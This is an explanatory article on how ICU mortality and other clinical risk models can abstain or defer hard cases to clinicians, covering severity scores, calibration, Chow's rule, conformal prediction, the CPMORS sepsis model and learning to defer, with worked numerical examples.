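# Deferring hard cases to clinicians in ICU mortality and other clinical risk models

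## ICU risk models and the option to abstain

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of an event, such as death in hospital or a serious infection. Doctors in intensive care units (ICUs) have had such models since the early 1980s, most often for predicting death. The models usually return a probability for every patient. In selective prediction, the model abstains on some patients, meaning that it withholds its prediction. If the case then passes to a named human decision-maker, who in an ICU is usually the doctor in charge, the abstention is called a deferral.

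### What the models take in and put out

ICU risk models use data that hospital staff record anyway: vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, laboratory values such as creatinine (a marker of kidney function), age, chronic illnesses and the diagnosis at admission. Older models turn these data into a severity score, a points system that sums up how ill a patient is. The best known is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation). Its second version, APACHE II (1985), assigns points for the worst value of each of twelve physiological measurements in the first 24 hours, and for age and certain chronic conditions. According to *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (Liberski, Czajka and colleagues, 2026), a total of 20 to 24 points means about a 40% risk of death for a medical patient and 30% for a surgical one.

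SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) began as the European equivalent. Its third version uses 20 variables from around the hour of admission. The patient's state before admission accounts for half of the model's explanatory power, far more than acute physiology does.

Behind most of these scores stands a logistic regression, which Keegan and Soares (2016), in *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*, write as

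ln(odds of death) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

Each X is an input, such as age or blood pH, and each β is a weight that the developers estimate from past patients. If the right-hand side comes to −1.39 for a patient, the odds of death are 0.25 (one death for every four survivors) and the probability is 20%. APACHE IV has 142 variables, most of them admission diagnoses. Its developers built it on data from 110,558 patients in 104 American ICUs.

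SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting), and staff can repeat it daily to follow a patient's course. Its designers warned in 1996 against using it to estimate one patient's risk of death, but researchers have used it to predict death because the total tracks mortality fairly well. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues published an update, SOFA-2, in October 2025 in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*. They drew on 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 ICUs in nine countries, changed several thresholds and added drugs and machines that were rare in the 1990s. Each extra point corresponds to about 1.38 times the odds of dying in the ICU. In one American database, the revision lowered the total for 40% of patients and raised it for 11%.

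Machine-learned models replace the fixed points with more flexible algorithms, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, that can use far more of the record. Two public databases supply most of the training data. One, MIMIC, comes from a single Boston hospital. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) reports 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 patients there between 2008 and 2022. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the other, eICU, which has 200,859 stays at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 355 studies of machine-learned ICU models and found that 58% had used MIMIC, so what researchers know about such models comes largely from one hospital.

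### What hospitals do with a predicted risk

ICU risk models are mainly used to compare units. A hospital divides the number of deaths it observed by the number the model predicted from its patients' conditions. The result, called the standardized mortality ratio, is below 1 if fewer patients died than predicted. Keegan and Soares say the models can also be used to identify low-risk patients who could do without an ICU bed and to help with end-of-life decisions. Doctors may consider a score when deciding who gets a bed (triage) or telling a family what to expect.

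The scores are less reliable for individual patients. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted mortality of 90%, about 100 will live, but clinicians cannot tell from the score which ones. Liberski and colleagues note that although ICU risk scores have existed for fifty years, no current ICU guideline bases specific clinical actions on them. They also note that the data are circular, because withdrawal of life support accounts for up to 80% of deaths after cardiac arrest, and a prediction of death can contribute to the death that then confirms it.

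A probability alone does not tell a doctor what to do. A doctor who reads "15%" might move the patient to an ordinary ward or keep them in the ICU. To turn the number into a decision, somebody has to set a threshold above which the model flags a patient as likely to die. A hypothetical ICU shows how much that threshold matters. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups: 700 with a 2% risk of death, 200 with a 15% risk and 100 with a 60% risk. If those risks are exactly right, 14, 30 and 60 patients die in the respective groups, 104 in all.

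With the threshold at 50%, the model flags only the last group. It catches 60 of the 104 deaths, so its sensitivity is 58%. The other 44 deaths are false negatives, patients the model predicted would survive. Forty of the flagged patients live, and these are false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the same model's sensitivity to 87% and its false alarms to 210. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse a missed death is than a false alarm. If it is ten times worse, the best threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

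### Measuring a model: AUROC and calibration

The most common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invented unit's model reaches 0.86. Among real models, APACHE IV had an AUROC of 0.88 in the data its developers used, and SOFA-2 has 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the old SOFA.

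Machine-learned models can score higher. Falcone, Forestiero and colleagues (2026) report 0.940 in *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data*. However, their inputs include discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of the stay, so the model could not have made these predictions at admission. Performance also tends to drop at new hospitals. In the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues, AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at hospitals that had contributed no training data, and only 14 of the 214 studies that predicted death had tested this.

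AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk would make an accurate set of risks too low but leave the AUROC unchanged. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, would get worse. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% die. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) uses the expected calibration error to measure calibration in models of ICU patients' diagnoses. This metric sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size, so a large gap in a small group can have little effect on the result.

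Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, report discrimination and calibration for 64,015 patients from MIMIC-IV. SOFA-2 had an AUROC of 0.77 overall, but 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. Calibration also varied with age. At a SOFA-2 total of 10, 19.3% of the youngest group died, compared with 24.5% of the oldest. Any single conversion from points to risk will therefore overestimate risk for the youngest patients or underestimate it for the oldest, and in this cohort it did both.

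A model can score well on both measures and still miss many deaths. *The Connected Intensive Care Unit Patient*, a study of eICU data, found that the predictions of a version of APACHE IV were reasonably accurate for patients who lived but not for patients who died. The paper treats this as a deficiency of the model, but some of the difference would exist even if every predicted risk were correct. In the invented unit, where every risk is correct, 44 of the 104 deaths are among patients with a risk of 15% or less, because there are so many of these patients.

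### Two kinds of uncertainty

Those 44 deaths illustrate a distinction that matters for abstention, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Two patients can have identical records and the same true risk of 15%, yet only one dies. No amount of additional training data would have allowed the model to predict which one. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and it remains because the record doesn't determine what will happen to the patient. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned. If the training data included only a handful of patients with some rare combination of illnesses, the model might estimate a risk of 15% when the true risk is 5% or 40%, and more such cases would narrow the range.

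Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, demonstrate the second kind with a model of heart disease. They trained a logistic regression on each of 1,000 random resamples of one dataset and compared the predictions for two patients. The average risks were close, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the predictions, which a single probability does not show, was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. They would want more information about the patient with the wider spread before deciding anything.

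A change in hospital, patients or treatments adds to the uncertainty, as do gaps in the record. SOFA-2 counts a missing measurement as normal, so the total score does not show the added uncertainty. The liver component was missing for 58% of the patients Ellen and colleagues studied.

A hard case is a patient on whom a given model is likely to be wrong, and how much a clinician can help depends on why the case is hard. If the model was trained on too few similar patients, a doctor with wider experience may well do better. If the record does not contain enough information to predict the outcome, the doctor can do better than the model only by knowing something that is not in the record, such as how the patient looks today or what the family has said about further treatment.

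### Selective prediction, formally

Older risk scores also leave some patients out. APACHE IV gives no prediction for burns patients, some transplant patients and in-hospital readmissions. Together with missing diagnoses, these exclusions leave roughly a third of eICU stays without a prediction. The exclusions follow fixed rules about types of patient, whereas in selective prediction, the choice to predict or abstain is made separately for each patient.

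It needs a predictor f, which is the ordinary model, and a selection function g, which gives each patient x a confidence score. With a threshold h, the combined system is

(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) ≥ h, and ⊥ if g(x) < h

where ⊥ stands for abstaining. A common choice for g is the probability of the likelier outcome. Another is entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the possible outcomes, which is highest when death and survival are equally likely; since high entropy means low confidence, the model then abstains above the threshold instead of below it.

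Coverage is the share of patients for whom the model gives a prediction, P(g(X) ≥ h). Selective risk is the model's average loss on these patients, E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g(X) ≥ h], where Y is the true outcome and the loss ℓ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Raising the threshold h lowers coverage, and plotting selective risk against coverage for every h gives the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence score g is useful, the error rate falls as coverage shrinks. If the score is random, the curve is flat, and if the score tends to be higher for patients the model gets wrong, the error rate rises as the model abstains more.

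In the invented unit, the model predicts death when the risk is above 50%, and its confidence is the probability of the more likely outcome. Its confidence is 98%, 85% and 60% for the three groups. At full coverage, the model makes 84 errors, a selective risk of 8.4%. Abstaining on the 60% group lowers coverage to 90% and selective risk to 4.9%. Abstaining on the 85% group as well lowers coverage to 70% and selective risk to 2%.

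The curve is well behaved, but it hides a loss of sensitivity. At 90% coverage, the model has deferred every patient it would have flagged as likely to die. It predicts survival for all 900 who remain, and 44 of them die. The error rate has almost halved, while sensitivity among the remaining patients has dropped from 58% to zero. An error rate that counts missed deaths and false alarms equally is therefore a poor guide to when an ICU model should abstain.

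### Chow's rule

The remedy is to put prices on the errors and on the deferral. Let a missed death cost c_m, a false alarm c_a and a deferral d, and let p be the patient's risk of death. Predicting survival then has an expected cost of p × c_m, and predicting death has one of (1 − p) × c_a. Chow's rule, after the engineer C. K. Chow, is to abstain when the cheaper of these two predictions still costs more than deferral:

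min(p × c_m, (1 − p) × c_a) > d

Abstaining has the lowest expected cost exactly when the predicted probability of death, p, lies between d/c_m and 1 − d/c_a, where d is the cost of a deferral, c_m the cost of a missed death and c_a the cost of a false alarm. If a missed death costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5, the limits are 0.5/10 = 5% and 1 − 0.5/1 = 50%. The model predicts survival below 5%, predicts death above 50%, and abstains in between. If both errors cost 1 and a deferral costs 0.2, the model abstains between 20% and 80%. The model never abstains once d reaches about 0.91 with the first pair of error costs, or 0.5 with the second.

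Kompa and colleagues give a loss function for the case where all errors count equally. It assigns 0 to a correct prediction, 1 to a wrong one and a fixed value in between to abstaining. A developer can instead require an error rate below a set limit, such as 2%, among the patients for whom the model makes a prediction. Kompa and colleagues note that either type of rule can be converted into the other.

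Applied to the invented unit, the two sets of costs give these results:

| Risk of death | Patients | Cheapest prediction (missed death 10, false alarm 1) | With deferral at 0.5 | Cheapest prediction (both errors 1) | With deferral at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 700 | survival, cost 0.20 | predict | survival, cost 0.02 | predict |
| 15% | 200 | death, cost 0.85 | abstain | survival, cost 0.15 | predict |
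| 60% | 100 | death, cost 0.40 | predict | death, cost 0.40 | abstain |

Under the first set of costs, the model defers the 200 patients at 15% risk to clinicians, and the expected total cost falls from 350 to 280. Under the second, it defers the 100 patients at 60%, and the expected total cost falls from 84 to 64. The two deferred groups do not overlap, even though the model and the patients are the same. The usual confidence scores, entropy and the probability of the likelier outcome, can only produce the second pattern because they rate a 15% risk and an 85% risk as equally certain. A hospital that considers a missed death much worse than a false alarm, but abstains when confidence is low, is therefore deferring the wrong patients by its own standards.

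The rule assumes that p is correct and that d is the same for every patient. Poor calibration violates the first assumption and shifts the band. For example, if a model estimates a 4% risk for an elderly patient whose true risk is 8%, it will predict survival when it should defer under the first set of costs. The second assumption is doubtful because part of the cost of a deferral is the chance that the clinician gets the case wrong, which probably varies between patients.

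People disagree about what an ICU model should do with hard cases, and their views fall roughly into three positions. Kompa and colleagues argue that a model should abstain when it is uncertain. One way to do this is conformal prediction, which returns a set of outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Others would have the model defer only where the clinician does better, using a rule trained on the expected errors of both, a method called learning to defer. A third group would give every patient a risk estimate and let the clinician decide how much weight it deserves. Much of the disagreement is about facts. If the model's errors fall on patients with high confidence scores, abstaining on low scores will not catch them. If clinicians judge the deferred patients no better than the model would have, deferring takes staff time without improving the judgments. And clinicians who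 learn that the model has abstained may decide differently than they would have without a model.

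## The case for abstaining when the model is uncertain

Physicians often ask a colleague for a second opinion on an unusual case. Kompa and colleagues argued in 2021 that a medical model should be able to prompt the same step by returning "I don't know". Four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models of the preceding years could not do this. If a model could abstain, they wrote, staff could order more laboratory tests when a prediction was uncertain. A model that locates organs on a scan could abstain on a patient with mirrored organs instead of misplacing them. Abstentions could also alert a hospital to patients unlike those in the training data, or to someone tampering with the inputs. Doctors who knew when to accept a prediction would have more reason to trust the model.

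The case for abstaining rests on the assumption that a wrong prediction does more harm than no prediction. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two relevant experiments. In the first, led by Sarah Jabbour in 2023, 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with systematically biased AI predictions than without AI. In the second, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI and then six written cases. Physicians with access to flawed advice on three of the cases averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice throughout. However, the experimenters controlled the errors in both studies. Abstaining when uncertain would have protected these clinicians only if a real model's confidence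 had been low on the same cases.

Kompa and colleagues would let a hospital keep displaying the model's output after the model abstains, with a warning that a human needs to look at the patient. This fits poorly with Jabbour's result. If doctors make mistakes because they have seen a wrong prediction, they may still make them when the prediction carries a warning.

Some proposals from 2026 also have the system recommend a next step. Medical Economics (2026) reports on a framework that includes an Epistemic Virtue Score, which compares a system's confidence with the available evidence. If the confidence is too high for the evidence, the system pauses and requests specific tests or recommends a specialist. The senior author, Leo Anthony Celi of MIT, also worked on the MIMIC and eICU databases. *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (Lesaca, 2026) likewise treats withholding an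 answer as a mark of safety.

Even models with good average performance need to defer uncertain cases to clinicians, according to research that Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* summarizes. The researchers built a tool that marks a "Gray Zone" of cases for human review and tested it on two FDA-cleared cancer-screening algorithms. Under the strictest safety requirements, the algorithm with the better performance figures was less safe than the other.

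### Computing a confidence score

The two usual confidence scores are the probability of the likelier outcome (the top class probability) and entropy, which for two outcomes runs from 0 to 0.69 in natural logarithms. With only two outcomes, both scores rank patients' uncertainty in the same order, so a hospital that wants to defer the least certain tenth of its patients will defer the same people either way. Neither score measures how much the predicted risk would have changed if the model had been trained slightly differently.

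An ensemble gives an estimate of that. Developers train several networks on the same data, run each patient through all of them, and take the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network. The software sets a random selection of the network's internal units to zero, computes the risk, and repeats this with a new selection each time. Two hypothetical patients show what the spread adds:

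| | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of death in five runs | 28%, 31%, 30%, 29%, 32% | 5%, 60%, 20%, 50%, 15% |
| Average risk | 30% | 30% |
| Top class probability | 70% | 70% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 points | 23.7 points |
| BALD | below 0.001 | 0.11 |

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is the entropy of the average risk minus the average entropy of the separate runs. It is close to zero whenever the runs agree, even if they all predict a 50% risk. It therefore measures epistemic uncertainty without the aleatoric uncertainty that entropy also includes.

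Ensembles multiply the computation needed for training, and Monte Carlo dropout multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. An option that needs less computation is to measure how far a patient lies from the training patients in the network's internal representation, for example with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Another is to compare the risk model with an alternative model built from the same data. *Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes an "unreliability score" of this type. Its developers conclude that the data represent high-scoring patients poorly and that clinicians should not use the risk model for them.

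Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, tested these families of scores on a language model that predicts death from clinical notes. The notes came from 34,692 patients in MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of MIMIC covering 2001 to 2012. They measured how well each score orders patients for abstention, on a scale where random abstention gets 0 and a perfect ordering gets 1. Over the first half of the abstentions, the top class probability reached 0.38 and the variance from Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.49. Scores that combine the top class probability with distance from the training data reached up to 0.47.

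The best score achieved about half of the possible gain, but it did not lead on other tasks. When the same researchers had a model assign diagnosis codes to MIMIC-IV records, dropout variance did slightly worse than random abstention (−0.04), while the top class probability scored 0.25. They warn that none of the methods guarantees high uncertainty for a wrong prediction. The mortality results also measure plain accuracy, which counts a missed death and a false alarm equally.

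### Conformal prediction on nineteen patients

Conformal prediction uses data from past patients to set the confidence threshold below which a model abstains, so that the error rate stays near a limit the hospital has chosen. The method works with any model that outputs a probability, including a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a hospital has a trained mortality model and knows the outcomes of 19 patients, of whom 15 survived and 4 died. These patients are the calibration set, and the developers must not have used them to train the model.

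1. Give each calibration patient a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. A survivor with a predicted risk of 10% gets 0.10. A patient who died despite a predicted risk of 35% gets 0.65.
2. Sort the scores. In this example the four highest are 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.85. The 0.55 belongs to a survivor, and the 0.65 and 0.85 to patients who died.
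3. Choose a confidence level and find the cut-off. With n calibration patients and a tolerated error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 90% confidence this is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.65. For 80% it is the 16th, 0.40.
4. For a new patient with a predicted risk of death p, test each outcome separately. "Dies" stays in the prediction set if 1 − p is no higher than the cut-off, and "survives" stays if p is no higher than the cut-off.

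At 90% confidence, "dies" therefore stays for any risk of 35% or more and "survives" for any risk up to 65%. There are four possible outputs:

| Predicted risk | Output at 90% confidence | Output at 80% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | survives | survives |
| 50% | both (defer) | neither (defer) |
| 80% | dies | dies |

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions among theirs. It has a 90% chance of landing in one of the first 18, in which case the set contains the true outcome. This holds even for a poor model, but a poor model has to return "both" more often to reach 90%, and "both" always counts as correct.

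The guarantee applies to all patients together, so when most of them survive, a hospital could meet its overall target and still exclude the true outcome for half of those who die. At 80% confidence, the cut-off of 0.40 excludes the true outcome for three of the 19 calibration patients, including two of the four who died.

Class-conditional (or Mondrian) conformal prediction deals with this by calibrating each outcome separately. For "dies", the hospital uses only the four patients who died. At 80% confidence, the cutoff is the score at position 5 × 0.8 = 4, counting from the lowest. The fourth score is 0.85, so "dies" stays in the prediction set for any risk of 15% or more. For "survives", the hospital uses only the 15 survivors. The position is 16 × 0.8 = 12.8, which rounds up to 13. The 13th score in this example is 0.30, so "survives" stays in the set for risks up to 30%.

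The model now defers patients with a risk between 15% and 30%, whereas the ordinary version deferred those between 40% and 60%. Chow's rule also lowers the band when a missed death is treated as worse than a false alarm. Here nobody has to specify how much worse, but tolerating the same error rate for a rare outcome as for a common one effectively gives each missed death more weight.

### CPMORS, a sepsis model that defers

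Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, applied the class-conditional version to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their model, CPMORS, combines many decision trees and uses 103 features from the first day in the ICU. They trained it on 13,397 patients from MIMIC-IV, calibrated it on 3,349 and tested it on another 4,187, of whom 691 died. They also ran it on 10,362 eICU patients without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.858 in MIMIC-IV and 0.800 in eICU.

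CPMORS expresses the cut-off as a p-value, roughly the share of calibration patients with a given outcome whose scores were at least as extreme as the new patient's. An outcome stays in the set if its p-value exceeds the tolerated error rate. Yang and colleagues give the example of a patient whose p-values are 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. The set contains neither outcome at 60% confidence, survival alone at 85% and both at 95%.

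At 90% confidence, their counts work out as follows:

| Output | MIMIC-IV patients | Of whom died | eICU patients | Of whom died |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survives | 2,200 | 77 (3.5%) | 4,509 | 224 (5.0%) |
| Both (defer) | 1,229 | 217 (17.7%) | 4,004 | 681 (17.0%) |
| Dies | 758 | 397 (52.4%) | 1,849 | 852 (46.1%) |

The paper reports an error rate of 10.5% in MIMIC-IV, against 34.6% for the same model without conformal prediction. The 10.5% is the number of wrong single answers divided by all patients, including the 29% on whom the model abstained. Among patients who received a single answer, the error rate was 14.8% in MIMIC-IV and 19.2% in eICU. Predicting survival for every MIMIC-IV patient would have been wrong 16.5% of the time, though it would have missed every death.

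The 34.6% comes from a version with a threshold so low that it misses only 77 deaths, the same number that CPMORS misses with abstention. That version raises 1,372 false alarms, compared with 361 for CPMORS. The difference is almost exactly the 1,012 survivors whom CPMORS deferred. Abstention therefore prevented no missed deaths in this comparison. It turned about a thousand false alarms and 217 correct predictions of death into requests for review. This is still a gain if reviewing a patient is much less of a burden than acting on a false alarm.

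Raising the confidence level reduces errors but defers more patients. At 85%, CPMORS defers 17% of MIMIC-IV patients and is wrong 17.6% of the time when it gives a single answer. At 95%, it defers half of them and the error rate drops to 9.9%. In eICU, it defers 63% of patients to clinicians at the 95% level.

Yang and colleagues see the deferred patients as cases where the model lacks the information to tell survivors from those who will die. Their data support this. In MIMIC-IV, the deferred patients who died had a median age of 75 and a median severity score of 58 on APS III, the physiological part of APACHE III, compared with 72 and 55 for the deferred patients who survived.

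They also point out that deferred survivors stayed in the ICU for a median of 89 hours, compared with 55 for other survivors, and take this as proof that a review was warranted. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 55-hour median covers only survivors whose survival the model predicted correctly, and leaves out the 361 it predicted would die. The comparison is therefore between medium-risk and low-risk patients, and one would expect the medium-risk patients to stay longer anyway.

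Almost half of the patients predicted to die survived, even though the class-conditional guarantee held fairly well. The guarantee limits the share of survivors who are wrongly predicted to die, which was 10.3%. But there were five survivors for every death, so these wrong predictions were nearly as numerous as the correct predictions of death. *Act or Defer* (Zitnik Lab, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called StratCP. It first selects patients for immediate action while capping the false discovery rate, the proportion of selected patients who should not have been selected. It then applies calibrated deferral to the remaining patients. For a hospital that plans to act on predictions of death, the false discovery rate is more useful to control.

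### What the guarantee depends on

The standard objection to conformal prediction is that its guarantee holds only on average. Kompa and colleagues compare this guarantee to telling a cancer patient the five-year survival rate for everyone with that cancer, when the patient wants a rate based on their own features. In general, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

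Class-conditional calibration partly addresses this problem by replacing one average with an average for each outcome. In the MIMIC-IV test, CPMORS gave a wrong single answer for 11.1% of the patients who died and 10.3% of those who survived, close to the guaranteed 10%. The small excess may be due to chance. It may also arise because Yang and colleagues used the calibration patients to tune the model's settings as well, which strictly speaking breaks the conditions of the guarantee. In eICU, the rates were 12.7% and 11.6%. No guarantee applied there because the patients came from other hospitals, and the main effect of that change was more deferrals.

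An error rate of 10% among all deaths can still mean 5% in one age group and 20% in another. A hospital could calibrate each age group separately, but every split leaves fewer patients for setting each cut-off. In the example with four deaths, class-conditional calibration fails at 90% confidence even without a split by age. The cut-off would be the score in position 4.5, rounded up to the fifth, and there are only four scores. The model could then never rule out death, so no patient would get "survives" as a single answer. Setting a cut-off requires at least nine deaths at 90% confidence and 19 at 95%.

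Even if a hospital's calibration set is large enough to produce a cut-off, the resulting error rate can miss the target, because the 90% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 50 deaths in the calibration set, the true error rate among deaths has a standard deviation of about four percentage points around the 10% target, so 6% or 14% would not be unusual. CPMORS had roughly 550 deaths to calibrate on, which reduces the standard deviation to a little over one point.

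Kladny and colleagues made this criticism in June 2026 in *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications*. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical website, they found that the theory stays valid for small calibration samples, but that the results vary widely and the prediction sets can become too large to help a physician. Their experiments used medical images, where a set may list several unrelated diseases. In mortality prediction, the largest possible set contains both outcomes, so the same weakness would appear as a high rate of deferral. Class-conditional calibration makes the problem worse, because the rarer outcome has to be calibrated on its own, smaller sample.

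### Patients unlike the training data

Supporters of abstention also expect it to protect patients of a kind absent from the training data. Conformal prediction does little for these patients when, as in CPMORS, it uses only the predicted risk. With two outcomes and a single predicted risk, the output "neither" means only that the risk falls in a middle band at a low confidence level, although Yang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the patient differs from the training data. In the example above, the patient at 50% changes from "both" to "neither" when the hospital lowers the confidence level from 90% to 80%. A highly unusual patient with a predicted risk of 3% would get "survives", as would any other patient with that risk.

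Earlier work had tried to build unfamiliarity into the abstention rule itself. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, trained a neural network to make predictions and to decide when to abstain, both at once. In the ideal case, their method makes a prediction for a patient x only if

H(x) + λ / p(x) < δ

Here H(x) is the entropy of the patient's outcome, p(x) is how common such patients are in the population the training data came from, δ is the penalty for abstaining, and λ sets how heavily rarity counts. A patient can fail the test because the outcome is hard to predict or because there are few similar patients. Feng and colleagues set δ to 0.5, the entropy of a 20% or 80% risk.

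They tested the method on deaths in hospital among MIMIC-III patients, using measurements from the first 48 hours. The training data contained only patients aged 40 or under, newborns included, and the researchers removed age from the inputs. They then applied the model to both younger and older patients and compared it with a network that abstains when entropy is high, with and without a separate outlier detector. The loss in the table is the average penalty for poor predictions, with every abstention counted as 0.5:

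| Method | Loss, 40 and under | Predictions given | Loss, over 40 | Predictions given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.113 | 96.7% | 0.467 | 96.6% |
| Entropy threshold | 0.220 | 97.2% | 0.903 | 97.2% |
| Entropy threshold and outlier detector | 0.200 | 91.7% | 0.809 | 74.1% |

Feng and colleagues' method roughly halved the loss in both age groups. They suggest that it has learned to distinguish unfamiliar patients whose outcomes are easy to predict from those whose outcomes are difficult. As a test of abstention, though, the result is discouraging. The loss was four times as high for older patients as for younger ones, yet the method made predictions for 96.6% of the older patients, practically the same share as for the young. Abstaining on every older patient would have given a loss of exactly 0.5, so the method barely improved on making no predictions for them,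 and the entropy threshold did much worse than making none.

The outlier detector flagged a quarter of the older patients as unusual and abstained on them, but they were the wrong ones to abstain on. After subtracting the fixed penalty for abstentions, the average loss on the patients who still received a prediction is about 0.92, with or without the detector.

Feng and colleagues got much better results when they trained on all ages. They estimated that their combined model's prediction sets contained the true outcome 95.3% of the time, and on test patients the sets contained it 95.0% of the time. In 2025, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested combined scores that also take unfamiliarity into account, and these scores beat the top class probability on MIMIC-III notes. That test did not hold out an age group or a hospital, so it does not show whether such scores would have done better on Feng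 and colleagues' older patients.

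## The case for deferring where the clinician does better

A patient who is hard for the model may be just as hard for the clinician. In the CPMORS test, the deferred patients who died were close in age and severity score to those who survived. If clinicians couldn't tell them apart at the bedside either, deferring them would gain nothing. Supporters of learning to defer therefore think the decision should depend on whether the clinician is more likely than the model to be right about a patient, rather than on how uncertain the model is.

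*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) named the method and illustrated it with skin cancer. Suppose a model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction. Handing over a case can also help when the model is fairly confident, if the doctor knows the illness well.

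Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to abstaining with a fixed penalty per deferral, as under Chow's rule, when the human's expected loss is the same for every patient.

### The team's error rate

Either the model or a clinician decides each case, so the team's errors are the model's errors on the cases it keeps plus the clinicians' errors on the rest. With c for coverage and e for an error rate,

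team error = c × e(model, kept) + (1 − c) × e(clinician, deferred)

If the model decided every case, the second term would be (1 − c) × e(model, deferred). Subtracting one total from the other gives the effect of deferral:

change in error = (1 − c) × [e(clinician, deferred) − e(model, deferred)]

Deferral is more accurate than the model alone only if clinicians make fewer errors than the model on the deferred cases. The model's accuracy on the kept cases doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same either way, and neither does the clinicians' average accuracy over all patients.

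Suppose a model predicts outcomes for 800 of 1,000 patients and is wrong for 5% of them. It defers the other 200 to clinicians, and would have been wrong for 30% of those.

| Who decides the 200 deferred cases | Errors on the 800 kept | Errors on the 200 deferred | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Clinicians who err on 25% | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Clinicians who err on 35% | 40 | 70 | 110 |

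Deferring to the first group of clinicians prevents 10 errors, while deferring to the second adds 10. Selective risk is 5% either way, so a risk-coverage curve would look equally good for both. Even with the better clinicians, the hospital needs 20 reviews to avoid one error. Determining which row real ICU doctors belong in requires measuring their performance.

A clinician error rate of 25% can also be an average over two very different groups. Suppose 100 of the deferred patients have a rare combination of illnesses, and clinicians are wrong about 15 of them. The other 100 have outcomes that can't be predicted from the record or at the bedside, and clinicians are wrong about 35. The model would be wrong about 30 in each group. Deferring all 200 avoids 10 errors, while deferring only the patients with rare combinations avoids 15 with half the reviews. If the model's confidence is the same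 for both groups, no confidence threshold can separate them, but a rule that accounts for the clinicians' past errors might.

The same subtraction works for a hospital that now relies on clinicians alone. Adding the model helps only if it makes fewer errors than they would on the cases it keeps. To outperform both the model alone and the clinicians alone, a team needs the model to be more accurate on the cases it keeps and the clinicians to be more accurate on the cases it defers.

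### Training the model and the handover rule

Madras and colleagues turned the team's error into something a computer can minimize. For each past patient, the loss is

(1 − s) × ℓ(outcome, model) + s × ℓ(outcome, clinician) + s × γ

where s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not, ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction, and γ is an optional charge for the clinician's time. The simpler version of their method puts two thresholds on a finished model's predicted risk and defers the patients in between. The fuller version trains a second output that also uses the patient's data. It can therefore treat two patients with the same risk differently if the clinician is reliable about only one of them.

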